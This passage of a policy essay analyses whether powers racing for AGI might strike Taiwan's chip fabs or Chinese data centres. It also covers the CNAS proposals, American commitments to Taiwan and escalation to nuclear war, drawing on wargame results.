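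The threat to SMIC's fabs would bother such leaders more. In the earlier invented example, the leading side starts with an advantage of 8 to 1. A strike on Taiwan cuts that to 4.4 to 1, but only to 7.3 to 1 if the rival's own fabs stop as well. To stop those fabs, however, Taiwan would have to fire missiles at the territory of a nuclear power.

Threatening to destroy the fabs if China invades might give China slightly more reason not to invade, but it offers almost no protection against an attack meant to destroy them.

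### If the United States were losing

An American government that feared losing the race would have no reason to attack Taiwan while the island was outside Chinese control, because Taiwan's fabs would be America's best means of catching up. If it did attack, it would target data centres or fabs in China.

The choice between attacking China's fabs and attacking its data centres would depend on how close China was to AGI. Stopping all of Huawei's production at the start of 2026 would have reduced China's computing power by about a third at the end of the year, leaving imports aside. That might matter if AGI were several years away. If China were only months from AGI, an attack on its fabs would come too late, and only the data centres would be worth hitting.

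Taiwan's fabs would become a target if China captured them and got them working again, because they would then effectively be Chinese chip plants, and potentially China's best.

Bombing China's data centres might not stop its AI development. With about a seventh of America's computing power, China would probably need a more efficient way of building AI to get ahead. Such a method would need fewer chips, so the data centres that survived an attack might be enough to continue. Chinese developers could also copy a trained model to another site before the attack. The United States would do better to steal the method and use it with about seven times as much computing power.

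### The CNAS proposals

The most prominent recent discussion of these options is the August 2026 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting that it will arrive. He considers what Washington and Beijing would do while both pursued AGI, when one was close to it, when only one had it, and when both had it.

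Two of the nine recommendations in its summary concern a Chinese lead. One is to hold the exercise mentioned earlier, which would test "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. The other is to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. The summary also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI, but it doesn't mention military strikes.

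*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage from Stokes's report in which the United States is the "laggard state" and might sabotage Chinese AGI through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he treats missiles and bombs as the last option, "the most dangerous" and the one with the greatest risk of escalation.

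At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to a summary of a *South China Morning Post* article in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), published by 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada. The summary includes preventive strikes, before China had AGI, among the options in Stokes's report. It also quotes him indirectly as admitting that for decades American intelligence agencies hadn't organised themselves to steal technological secrets.

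The report supposes AGI for the sake of argument and doesn't forecast it, but Wilkins and TechRadar both write that it treats AGI as inevitable. Their headlines also make the proposal sound more like a call for war than it is. Still, Stokes does want the government to plan for the option.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that attacking data centres because of what they might do in future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers, 华侨网 reported. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared the idea to terrorism and warned that it could become official policy, noting that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, had later coordinated Asia policy at the White House. But even 华侨网's hostile account acknowledges that a think-tank report isn't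 government policy.

TechRadar asks two better questions: how Washington would verify that China had AGI, and whether China could justify bombing American data centres on the same grounds. An exercise like the RAND ones mentioned earlier could at least make officials face the first question. In those exercises, according to Predd and colleagues, a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a sudden crisis. Here, participants could receive ambiguous intelligence about a Chinese breakthrough and have to say how sure they would need to be before recommending an attack.

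Any argument that justifies the United States bombing Chinese data centres to prevent a Chinese AGI also justifies China bombing American ones, and Taiwan's fabs would be a much easier target. If Washington planned openly for such attacks, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that it considered AI infrastructure a legitimate target. They would also know that the fabs American AI depends on, unlike China's own data centres, are not on the territory of a nuclear power.

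## What protects Taiwan without a defence treaty

Mutual assured destruction doesn't by itself protect Taiwan or any other third party. It describes the relation between two arsenals and doesn't oblige either country to protect anyone else. It already existed between the United States and the Soviet Union when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and American forces stayed out of both countries.

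An ally gets extended deterrence, which depends on the attacker believing that the protector would fight. A treaty can strengthen that belief but can't guarantee it, and governments have sometimes made nuclear threats on behalf of places no treaty covered.

### What American treaties promise

The best-known American promise is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO. Members agree to regard an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each member then decides how to help. It can use armed force, but it could also decide that sanctions or a shipment of weapons was enough.

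In its treaties with Japan, South Korea and Australia, the United States recognises that an attack on its partner would endanger its own peace and safety, and declares that it would act in line with its constitution. The treaties don't treat an attack on one member as an attack on all.

| Text | Where it applies | What the United States undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | Europe and North America | To take "such action as it deems necessary" |
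| ANZUS treaty, with Australia (1951) | The Pacific area | To "act to meet the common danger" |
| Treaty with South Korea (1953) | Territory under South Korean control | The same |
| Treaty with Japan (1960) | Territory under Japanese administration | The same |
| Taiwan Relations Act (1979) | Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands | To "determine" what action is "appropriate" |

None of these texts mentions nuclear weapons. The American "nuclear umbrella", the threat of nuclear retaliation for an attack on an ally, rests on official statements, joint planning and the nuclear forces themselves. A country can therefore be under the umbrella without belonging to NATO. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, President Biden assured South Korea that the United States would back South Korean defence with all American capabilities, including nuclear ones. Japan and Australia also rely on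 American nuclear forces.

Under American law, the United States also designates some countries "major non-NATO allies", which gives them easier access to American weapons, surplus equipment and joint research but doesn't commit the United States to defend them. Egypt and Tunisia have this status, and the United States has never promised to fight for either. Taiwan isn't formally designated, but a 2002 law, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Military Assistance and Sales*, requires American officials to treat it "as though it were designated" a major non-NATO ally when they transfer weapons to it.

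### What American law says about Taiwan

Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in April 1979, after President Carter had recognised the government in Beijing and given notice that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Under the Act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Taiwan Relations* (2024), the United States is to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons. It is also to regard any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, "including by boycotts or embargoes", as a threat to peace in the region, and it must maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion that would endanger Taiwan's security or its "social or economic system".

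American law does not promise that the United States will use its capacity to resist an attack on Taiwan. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president must inform Congress promptly if a threat arises, and the two "shall determine, in accordance with constitutional processes, appropriate action". They could lawfully choose sanctions or a protest, whereas the United States has declared to its treaty partners that it would act.

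An attack on the fabs would clearly fall within the act's wording, because it would wreck Taiwan's largest industry. Some later legislation fits such an attack less well. In 2021 Congress made it American policy to be able to resist a "fait accompli", which it defined as an invasion that seizes control of Taiwan before the United States can respond effectively. Missiles that destroyed a few factories without a landing wouldn't meet that definition. A 2024 law requires American officials to plan sanctions with European governments in case of "significant action against Taiwan". Lawmakers evidently had other kinds of attack in mind, since their examples are a blockade, the seizure of outlying islands and a cyberattack, but the list isn't exhaustive, so officials could add a missile strike.

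It is also unclear whether the US nuclear umbrella covers Taiwan. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of its "allies and partners". Taiwan could count as a partner. Washington has never promised to use nuclear weapons on Taiwan's behalf or ruled out doing so.

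### The nuclear threats of the 1950s

American leaders were once much more explicit. In September 1954 Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy, also called Kinmen, an island a few kilometres off the mainland that Taiwan's government still held. Washington and Taipei signed a defence treaty that December, but it covered only Taiwan and the Pescadores. After Chinese troops captured a smaller island in January 1955, Congress authorised President Eisenhower to use force to defend Taiwan and any related positions he thought necessary. In March he told reporters he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". China offered talks in April, and the shelling died down.

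A second Taiwan Strait crisis began in August 1958. The fullest account of American planning in that crisis is Morton Halperin's *The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis* (1966), a study written for the Pentagon from secret records. The government released a censored version in 1975. In 2021 Daniel Ellsberg drew public attention to the missing pages, which he had copied half a century earlier, around the time he leaked the Pentagon Papers.

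According to Halperin, American military leaders thought they would need nuclear weapons to defeat a major attack on the islands. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a plan to begin by bombing Chinese airfields near the coast. If China kept fighting, he saw no alternative to nuclear strikes deeper inland, as far north as Shanghai. He expected nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly Okinawa, where the United States had bases. The retaliation would have come from the Soviet Union, because China had no nuclear weapons yet. Twining argued that the United States had to accept those consequences if it meant to hold the islands.

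Eisenhower was more cautious. He wanted American forces to rely on conventional weapons at first, and he kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself. The US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships most of the way to Quemoy, and in October China suspended the shelling. China later resumed the shelling on alternate days, as a kind of ritual, but never attempted a landing.

The threats may not have saved the islands. Mao seems to have had limited aims in 1958, and he ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships. That order suggests he wanted to avoid a war with the United States, but he might have wanted to avoid a conventional war just as much as a nuclear one. Historians generally count American nuclear threats among Mao's reasons for approving China's nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during the first crisis.

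The 1950s crises also show that extended deterrence doesn't require a treaty. The United States planned for nuclear war over islands that its treaty with Taiwan didn't cover. But Eisenhower hesitated, even though China had no nuclear weapons of its own to strike back with.

The US defence treaty with Taiwan ended on 1 January 1980, and around 1981 China deployed missiles that could reach the mainland United States. A president who made Eisenhower's threat today would therefore have no treaty to support it and would put American cities at risk from China itself.

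The United States still showed that it might intervene. In March 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before the island's first direct presidential election. President Clinton responded by sending two aircraft carriers and their escorts to the area, but he made no nuclear threat.

### Strategic ambiguity

Since 1979 American governments have generally refused to say whether they would fight for Taiwan, a practice known as strategic ambiguity. It is meant to discourage China from attacking, since the Americans might intervene, and to discourage Taiwan from provoking China by declaring formal independence, since American help might not come.

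President Biden came close to abandoning this ambiguity. Four times in 2021 and 2022 he said or implied that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time his staff said that policy hadn't changed. In 2020 Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations had argued for making such a commitment official, because China's growing strength made ambiguity less likely to deter it. But Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that more expressions of American resolve could provoke a war by persuading Beijing that its opportunity to take Taiwan was closing.

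Ambiguity can deter an attack on the fabs because leaders with a lot to lose don't need to be certain that the United States would fight. In the earlier calculation, a losing power that thought nuclear war ten times as bad as losing the race would attack only if it put the chance of nuclear war below 4.5 per cent. Suppose its leaders see a 50 per cent chance that the United States would fight, and a 10 per cent chance that the fighting would then become nuclear. The combined chance is 5 per cent, so they hold back. If they lower their estimate that the United States would fight to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 3 per cent and they attack.

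These numbers are invented, and real leaders don't calculate like this. But the example shows why a casual remark by an American president might matter. Deterrence can fail without any change to the fabs or the arsenals if Chinese leaders become confident enough that the United States would stay out.

### What would make an American threat believable

Leaders in Beijing have to infer American resolve from what the United States stands to lose, where it has placed its forces and how it has behaved before.

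China probably cares more about Taiwan than the United States does. Chas Freeman, a former American diplomat, recalled a Chinese general telling him in 1995 that the Americans could threaten China with nuclear weapons in the 1950s because China couldn't hit back. Now that it could, the general said, the Americans wouldn't make such threats, because they cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) similarly argues that Washington shouldn't risk war with a nuclear power over something secondary to most Americans.

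A Chinese leader who attacked would also have to care more about Taiwan than about Shanghai. The aim of an attack on the fabs would be to slow American AI, which China may want much less than it wants to rule the island. Beijing could forgo such a strike without giving up its claim to Taiwan. The strike should therefore be somewhat easier to deter than an invasion, provided that China isn't planning both.

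American forces in Taiwan used to make US intervention more likely, because a Chinese attack would almost certainly have killed Americans. Thousands of American troops served on the island during the Cold War, and the United States kept nuclear weapons there from 1958 to 1974. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar argument about the garrison in West Berlin in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The garrison was too small to stop the Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would make it hard for the United States to stay out.

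The last American units left Taiwan in 1979, and only military trainers, probably a few hundred at most, serve there now. The nearest large American force is on Okinawa, about 600 kilometres away. China could bomb every chip factory on the island without hitting an American base. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), found little evidence that small garrisons prevent attacks, because an attacker may expect to win before reinforcements arrive. That reasoning applies especially to missile strikes, which could be over within an hour.

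Reputation is the third reason to believe the United States would defend Taiwan, but its importance is disputed. If the United States abandoned Taiwan, Japan and South Korea might conclude that it would abandon them too. That risk gives Washington a reason to fight even if it cares little about Taiwan itself. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used much the same argument about Quemoy in 1958. But the political scientist Daryl Press found in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in several crises judged their opponents mainly by present power and interests, and paid little attention to whether those opponents had kept earlier promises.

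If Press is right, abandoning Taiwan would harm America's other alliances less than Dulles would have feared, and a president would have less reason to fight for the sake of reputation. The lack of a treaty should also limit the harm, since Washington could truthfully tell Tokyo that it had never promised Taiwan what it promised Japan. But this might not reassure the Japanese much, because they would have lost a friendly neighbour and would face Chinese bases a little over 100 kilometres from their nearest island.

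### Two meanings of the silicon shield

The term "silicon shield" usually means that China is discouraged from attacking Taiwan because it also needs the island's chips. It can also mean that the United States would defend Taiwan because it can't do without them.

Taiwanese officials now openly rely on the second idea. Asked in November 2026 about President Trump's meetings with Xi, Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi called Taiwan "structurally important" and said it stood "in the middle of the whole AI revolution", according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*. Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations supports him on the facts, and she thinks the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance to Washington more than to Beijing. Even companies trying to reduce their reliance on Nvidia still need Taiwan. AMD's Helios system uses several Taiwanese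 suppliers, and OpenAI had TSMC make the first chip it designed.

Defense Priorities doubts that chips justify a war, because a war between great powers would harm the United States far more than losing the chips. The Bloomberg Economics estimates give this some support. They imply that a war would cost the United States about twice as much in its first year as a blockade, even without counting deaths or the risk of nuclear attack. The Defense Priorities paper dates from when 5-nanometre chips were the newest, before much of the AI boom, but most of its reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the chip market.

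That is a good argument against fighting for the chips, but a weaker one against threatening to fight. If the threat works, the United States keeps its supply of chips and avoids a war. But Chinese leaders can make the same calculation, and may conclude that a president who understood the consequences of a war would not go to war to protect factories.

American dependence on Taiwan's chips, the "silicon shield", also offers weaker protection against an attack on the fabs themselves. In a blockade, American forces could fight to get chips out, and in an invasion they could try to stop China from capturing the fabs. A successful missile strike would leave no production to save. Washington therefore has a strong reason to prevent such a strike but would have much less reason to fight after one.

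New fabs in Arizona may also weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. Goldstein has the opposite worry, that TSMC's plan to spend $250 billion on ten American plants might come to look like "a large bribe" to secure military protection. The investment could certainly win TSMC political support in Arizona. But each working plant there makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan, so over a decade or so the investment seems more likely to weaken the economic case for defending the island. That effect will be small until Arizona can package its own processors and supply most of America's needs.

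Hsiao and Defense Priorities both consider the shield a weak restraint on Beijing. Hsiao says Xi has tied his legacy to unification, whatever the economic benefit. Defense Priorities thinks Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it believes it would otherwise lose Taiwan for good. It also quotes a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. The remark shows that the fabs can attract an attack as well as discourage one, though it isn't government policy. Defense Priorities adds that belief in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low military spending, which would make the island easier to attack.

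### Trump, Xi and the arms package

Trump has neither promised to defend Taiwan nor said that he wouldn't. In a television interview in November 2025, he declined to say what he would do and claimed that Xi knew the answer.

In December 2025 Trump approved arms sales to Taiwan worth $11 billion, but a second package, worth about $14 billion, has been waiting for most of 2026. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, Trump said he hadn't decided whether to approve it (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays*). He also said that month that it could serve as a bargaining chip with China (NDTV). In June he was still "looking at that", and said he would always talk to Taiwan's president, William Lai (Taipei Times, 2026, *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*). At the end of September the package remained on hold, although Taiwan's defence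 minister said American policy on arms sales hadn't changed (ABC News, 2026, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*).

The bargaining-chip remark conflicts with two older American positions. In 1982 President Reagan gave Taiwan the Six Assurances, one of which was that the United States hadn't agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. In 2017 Congress declared that the sales should depend "solely on the needs of Taiwan", though this statement of opinion doesn't bind the president.

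The delay matters particularly for the fabs because the package includes Patriot missiles, an air-defence radar and an automated command system, which would help Taiwan shoot down missiles aimed at its factories. Taiwan's defences would be unlikely to stop a large attack, but they could force China to fire more missiles and make a limited strike less certain to succeed. Holding the package back therefore weakens deterrence by denial, and it may also lead Beijing to think that American support is negotiable.

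China made Taiwan central to all three of the year's summits with the United States. In Beijing in May, Xi called it the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. In Washington in September, Chinese officials urged the United States to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, and Taiwan's foreign ministry objected to Beijing's account of the talks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump to do "the right thing" over Taiwan and avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

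According to Chinese state media, Trump replied in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence. The reported wording was not a concession. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) explains that it is the long-standing American position and leaves the outcome to the two sides, whereas opposing independence would put Washington on Beijing's side.

Trump was warm towards Xi in public. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes him as saying that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Good relations could make a Chinese attack less likely, because China would have more to lose. But they could also lead Chinese leaders to think that Trump wouldn't want to sacrifice the relationship for Taiwan. The public record doesn't show which effect is stronger.

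Congress is more consistently on Taiwan's side. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Chen said that support for Taiwan was strong in both parties and that the timing of the arms sale was up to Trump. According to UDN's *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定*, a House committee has approved the Taiwan PLUS Act, which would cut Congress's review of such sales to 15 days. A shorter review wouldn't help with a package the president hasn't sent to Congress. On 4 December Trump attended a groundbreaking ceremony for TSMC's expansion in Arizona. Asked by reporters later that day about the $14 billion package, he said, "We will make a decision."

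### Japan's position

The United States would find it very hard to fight for Taiwan without its bases in Japan, and a 1960 agreement requires it to consult Tokyo before using them for combat elsewhere. Japan's forces are allowed to join a war if an attack on a country with close ties to Japan threatens Japan's survival. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan involving warships could create such a situation. No sitting prime minister had been so explicit, and she refused to withdraw the remark.

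China responded angrily. Its ambassador to the United Nations said China would exercise its right of self-defence if Japan attempted an armed intervention, according to CFR's *China in the Indo-Pacific* (2025). The Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch* (2025) reported Chinese military activity around Taiwan after Takaichi spoke. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* recorded a spike in escalatory Chinese moves near Japan that November and December.

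Takaichi's remark makes Japanese involvement in a blockade or an invasion more likely, but she described a possibility and made no promise to act. A missile attack on the fabs alone is further from her example because it needn't involve warships. Unless American forces were also attacked, the Japanese government would have to argue that Taiwan itself was a country with close ties to Japan, although it doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state. Losing Taiwan's chips would badly damage Japan's economy, but no Japanese government has had to decide whether that would threaten the country's survival in the legal sense.

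### Chinese forces around Taiwan

At one point in early November 2026, China had more than 100 navy and coastguard vessels in the region, according to a senior Taiwanese security official quoted in Khaleej Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The official said the naval deployment was larger than in the December 2025 blockade exercise, and that the forces had simulated attacks on cities, including Taiwan's. China hadn't announced any exercise. It said one of its aircraft carriers was on "routine" training not directed at any country.

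The same official said that a Chinese submarine had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile from the Yellow Sea towards the Chinese mainland. If so, China was practising with the part of its nuclear force that would be hardest for the United States to destroy. That is also the part that makes a promise to Taiwan dangerous for the United States to keep.

The official called the drills "silent intimidation" timed to pressure governments before the Shenzhen summit. But *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) concludes that the activity probably came from several overlapping operations, not a single exercise. Taiwanese officials know more than outside analysts about where the ships were, but they also have a reason to stress the threat while a large arms package awaits approval.

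Taiwan's defence ministry detected 49 Chinese military aircraft in one 24-hour period in early November, the most on any day of 2026 up to then. But the year's total to that point, 2,335, was about 49 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, according to Antena 3's *Amenințarea în jurul Taiwanului crește* (2026). Chinese activity at sea rose over the same months, so China may have shifted its effort from aircraft to ships.

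On 12 November, as the drills were winding down, Xi gave a major speech on Taiwan in which he urged peaceful unification and didn't mention force. China could attack the fabs with missiles already on the mainland, so neither the speech nor the ship counts would be much use as a warning.

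## How a strike on the fabs could lead to nuclear war

A conventional missile attack on Taiwan's fabs would lead to nuclear war only if American leaders decided to fight, the fighting spread beyond Taiwan, and one government then used a nuclear weapon, by choice or by mistake. Leaders could stop at any of these points, but each step would give the other side a military reason to take the next.

### From the fabs to the mainland

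Suppose China fires missiles at the fabs in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan and nothing else. Taiwan is so close that short-range missiles with conventional warheads would be enough. Taiwan might respond by firing cruise missiles at the launch bases. The American president could limit the US response to sanctions, or send ships and aircraft to protect Taiwan from a second attack.

Those forces would depend on a few bases in Japan and on Guam, an American island about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. Aircraft are easiest to destroy while they are parked, so Chinese commanders who expected the United States to fight would have a strong reason to attack the bases first. American commanders know this, so they would want to destroy China's missile launchers before they could fire. The launchers are on the Chinese mainland, along with the airfields and ports that China would need for a longer war.

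Both sides would make these decisions under great strain. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* describes 24 runs of a conventional wargame of a Chinese invasion. The invasion usually failed, but American and allied forces lost hundreds of aircraft, dozens of ships and tens of thousands of troops defeating it.

The fighting could still stay within geographical limits. In a later series of games, described in Mark Cancian's *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), the rules sometimes barred American teams from attacking the mainland, and China teams sometimes spared Guam and Japan in return. When American teams did attack the mainland, China teams often cited those attacks to justify conventional attacks on Japan.

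A strike on the fabs alone leaves more opportunity to stop escalation than an invasion does. According to CSIS wargames cited by Williams (2025) in *Project Atom 2025*, American forces would have to join the fighting within days to prevent a successful invasion. Once the fabs were destroyed, American forces would have nothing left to save by acting quickly, so a president could take time to consult Japan and reinforce bases, and might never order an attack.

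### Why a conventional attack can look safe

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out that under mutual assured destruction, each side may feel freer to fight a smaller war if it doesn't expect the other to start a nuclear one. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. The usual example is the Kargil war of 1999. A year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought to retake the positions but kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line.

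A Chinese leader might reason that no American president would risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles over some factories in Hsinchu, so a conventional strike would bring a conventional response at worst. A larger Chinese arsenal makes that reasoning more persuasive. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) concludes that stronger nuclear forces give China more freedom of action in a conflict over Taiwan. American planners could use the same argument to convince themselves that bombing the Chinese mainland was safe.

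The argument works only if a conventional war would stay conventional. According to Williams, prominent Chinese strategists think nobody could control a war after the first use of nuclear weapons, and they expect both governments to hold back for that reason. They may well be right about the lack of control, but the two governments could still fail to avoid nuclear war, particularly if each was counting on the other's restraint.

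In the previous section's invented example, a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war was just enough to stop an attack. If Chinese leaders decided that their new missiles had halved the chance of a conventional war becoming nuclear, they would estimate the risk at 2.5 per cent and attack, even if the missiles hadn't changed the real risk.

### Using a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat

A government that is losing a conventional war might use nuclear weapons deliberately. A leader who expects to lose power or his life if defeated may take a terrible risk for a small chance of avoiding defeat, a choice political scientists call "gambling for resurrection."

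Suppose a Chinese leader rates a ceasefire that leaves his troops holding part of Taiwan at 0, a humiliating defeat at −80 and nuclear war at −100. If using a nuclear weapon has an even chance of bringing the ceasefire and otherwise leads to nuclear war, the gamble is worth −50, which is better than defeat. But if the Americans offer him a dignified withdrawal that he rates at −30, he should take it. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why an acceptable way out could prevent nuclear use even when the threat of retaliation couldn't.

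The Atlantic Council's *Adapting US strategy to account for China's transformation* (2024) finds that a Taiwan crisis could, in some circumstances, be a near-existential threat to Xi's rule and provoke China to use nuclear weapons first. The wargame behind that finding was set in 2032. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Chinese troops in the game had secured only a weak foothold on Taiwan, American and Taiwanese forces had destroyed their reinforcements, and China had no credible way to claim victory.

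A government might also use one or two nuclear weapons to frighten its enemy into stopping, with little thought of the military effect. It could explode a warhead over empty sea as a demonstration, or high in the atmosphere to create an electromagnetic pulse, which disrupts electronics over a wide area without directly killing anyone on the ground. It could do this before it was close to defeat. But the enemy would have to understand that the attack was limited and decide to give in, and it could instead conclude that worse was coming.

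### Missiles that could carry either warhead

A government that was not losing could also use nuclear weapons if it feared they were about to be destroyed. China's DF-26 missile is the best-known reason to worry about this. It travels by truck, has a range of about 4,000 kilometres (enough to reach Guam), and can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Satellite photographs of the truck don't show which kind of warhead the missile has.

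American commanders would want to destroy as many DF-26 missiles as possible to protect Guam and their aircraft carriers. Suppose a unit has 20 of them, and four have nuclear warheads. If the Americans destroy ten at random, they will on average destroy two of the four nuclear ones. The Americans may think they have only attacked a conventional threat, but Chinese leaders will have lost half of the unit's nuclear missiles and can't be sure that the Americans weren't aiming at those.

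The Americans would face the same uncertainty if China fired a DF-26 at Guam, since they couldn't tell whether its warhead was nuclear until it landed. They could wait to find out, because even a nuclear attack on Guam would leave most American nuclear forces intact.

Command systems create a similar problem. China may use the same headquarters, communications and radars for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to stop conventional missiles could also cut its leaders off from their nuclear units. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear launches, but they also help American forces respond to conventional missiles. According to Cancian, American officials have warned China that attacking these satellites would cross a red line, and Chinese strategists have replied that satellites used in a conventional war are legitimate targets.

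The danger from the DF-26 alone is probably modest. The missile can't reach the American mainland, and even if China lost all its DF-26s, it could still destroy American cities with its intercontinental missiles. Attacks on command systems are more worrying, because leaders who can't contact their forces can't easily find out how many have survived.

Little of this applies to the first hours of a strike on the fabs. China wouldn't need the DF-26 to hit Taiwan, and the problem would arise only once the United States began attacking missile forces on the mainland.

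### Launching on a warning

China's new silos give its leaders less time to think in a crisis. A missile in a silo can't be hidden, so it may survive an attack only if China launches it before the enemy's warheads arrive. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China, and one launched from a submarine could take half as long.

Chinese strategists call a launch on warning of an incoming attack an "early warning counterstrike". Between 2017 and 2021, according to Cancian, China deployed new long-range radars, one of them facing Alaska, and seven satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. The Pentagon said in 2023 that China was developing a posture in which some missile units would stay at high readiness while others stored their warheads, missiles and launchers separately. China hasn't announced a policy of launching on warning, and outsiders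 don't know how many missiles such a policy would cover.

Early warning counterstrike fits China's no-first-use pledge as long as the warning is correct, since the enemy has already fired. If the warning is false, China would be starting a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating. This could happen even if China fully intended to keep its pledge. The Center for Global Security Research thinks China may have abandoned the pledge, as some American officials assume, but that this isn't necessarily the most likely explanation for China's buildup.

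In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' alarm.

Petrov's reasoning would be less reassuring during a war over Taiwan, when Chinese officers would already be seeing American missiles and bombers and a small nuclear attack would be plausible. American bombing might also have disabled some of their radars. But China would still have mobile missiles and submarines that could survive an attack, so its leaders wouldn't have to act immediately on a warning of nuclear attack. They could wait longer if they had more of those weapons.

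### The CSIS–MIT games

The most detailed evidence on how a war over Taiwan might become nuclear comes from the games in *Confronting Armageddon*. CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the same wargame 15 times with 85 players, all but one of whom played only once. About a third were senior figures, such as generals, admirals and former high officials. Cancian and Heginbotham disclose that the US Department of Defense paid for the research.

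Each game began with a Chinese invasion in 2028. Players acted as military commanders on American, Japanese and Chinese teams, and the American team also controlled Taiwan's forces. Each turn represented three and a half days. The organisers used tables of probabilities to decide who won each battle. Between games, they varied how freely the Americans could attack the mainland and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons, which produce smaller explosions.

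Players could only recommend nuclear use. The organisers acted as the national leaders and approved every request because they wanted to study as many cases of nuclear use as possible. They didn't tell the players in advance that they would do this. After each turn, the teams could exchange notes and propose a ceasefire. The standard terms ranged from a Chinese surrender to an American withdrawal, with two compromises in between. Under one, Chinese troops would leave in stages and any prisoners would go home, and under the other, China would keep the part of Taiwan it held.

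In eight of the 15 games, one side used nuclear weapons to destroy forces, bases or cities. In two others, China used only an electromagnetic pulse, and in the remaining five nobody used a nuclear weapon.

### When the invasion failed

China's invasion usually began well, but by some point between the third and fifth weeks, China had lost too many landing ships to supply its troops on the island. Of the twelve China teams that reached this point, seven attacked with nuclear weapons and five accepted a phased withdrawal.

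The discussions that led to nuclear use were mainly about what defeat would do to the Communist Party. The United States had about 1,550 warheads in the game and China had 840, but this advantage made no difference. The China teams knew that the United States could devastate their country, but according to *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Matthew Cancian, 2025), it didn't matter to them whether 300 or 1,000 American warheads might do it.

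| Game | China's first nuclear attack* | American response | How the war ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A leadership bunker in Taipei | Conventional war, then a nuclear attack on Ningbo when China threatened Japan | Destruction of cities on both sides |
| 4 | Troops on Taiwan | Nuclear attacks on China's nuclear forces, then on cities | Destruction of cities on both sides |
| 5 | Troops on Taiwan | About ten nuclear weapons against Chinese troops on the island | China lost its foothold, and Taiwan didn't become independent |
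| 9 | Troops on Taiwan, and a demonstration off Hawaii | Conventional war | China kept part of Taiwan |
| 10 | An American carrier group | Conventional attacks on early-warning systems | Destruction of cities on both sides |
| 11 | Air bases in Japan and troops on Taiwan | Nuclear attacks on China's nuclear forces | China kept part of Taiwan |
| 13 | Troops on Taiwan | Ceasefire | China kept part of Taiwan |

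*Leaving out electromagnetic pulses.

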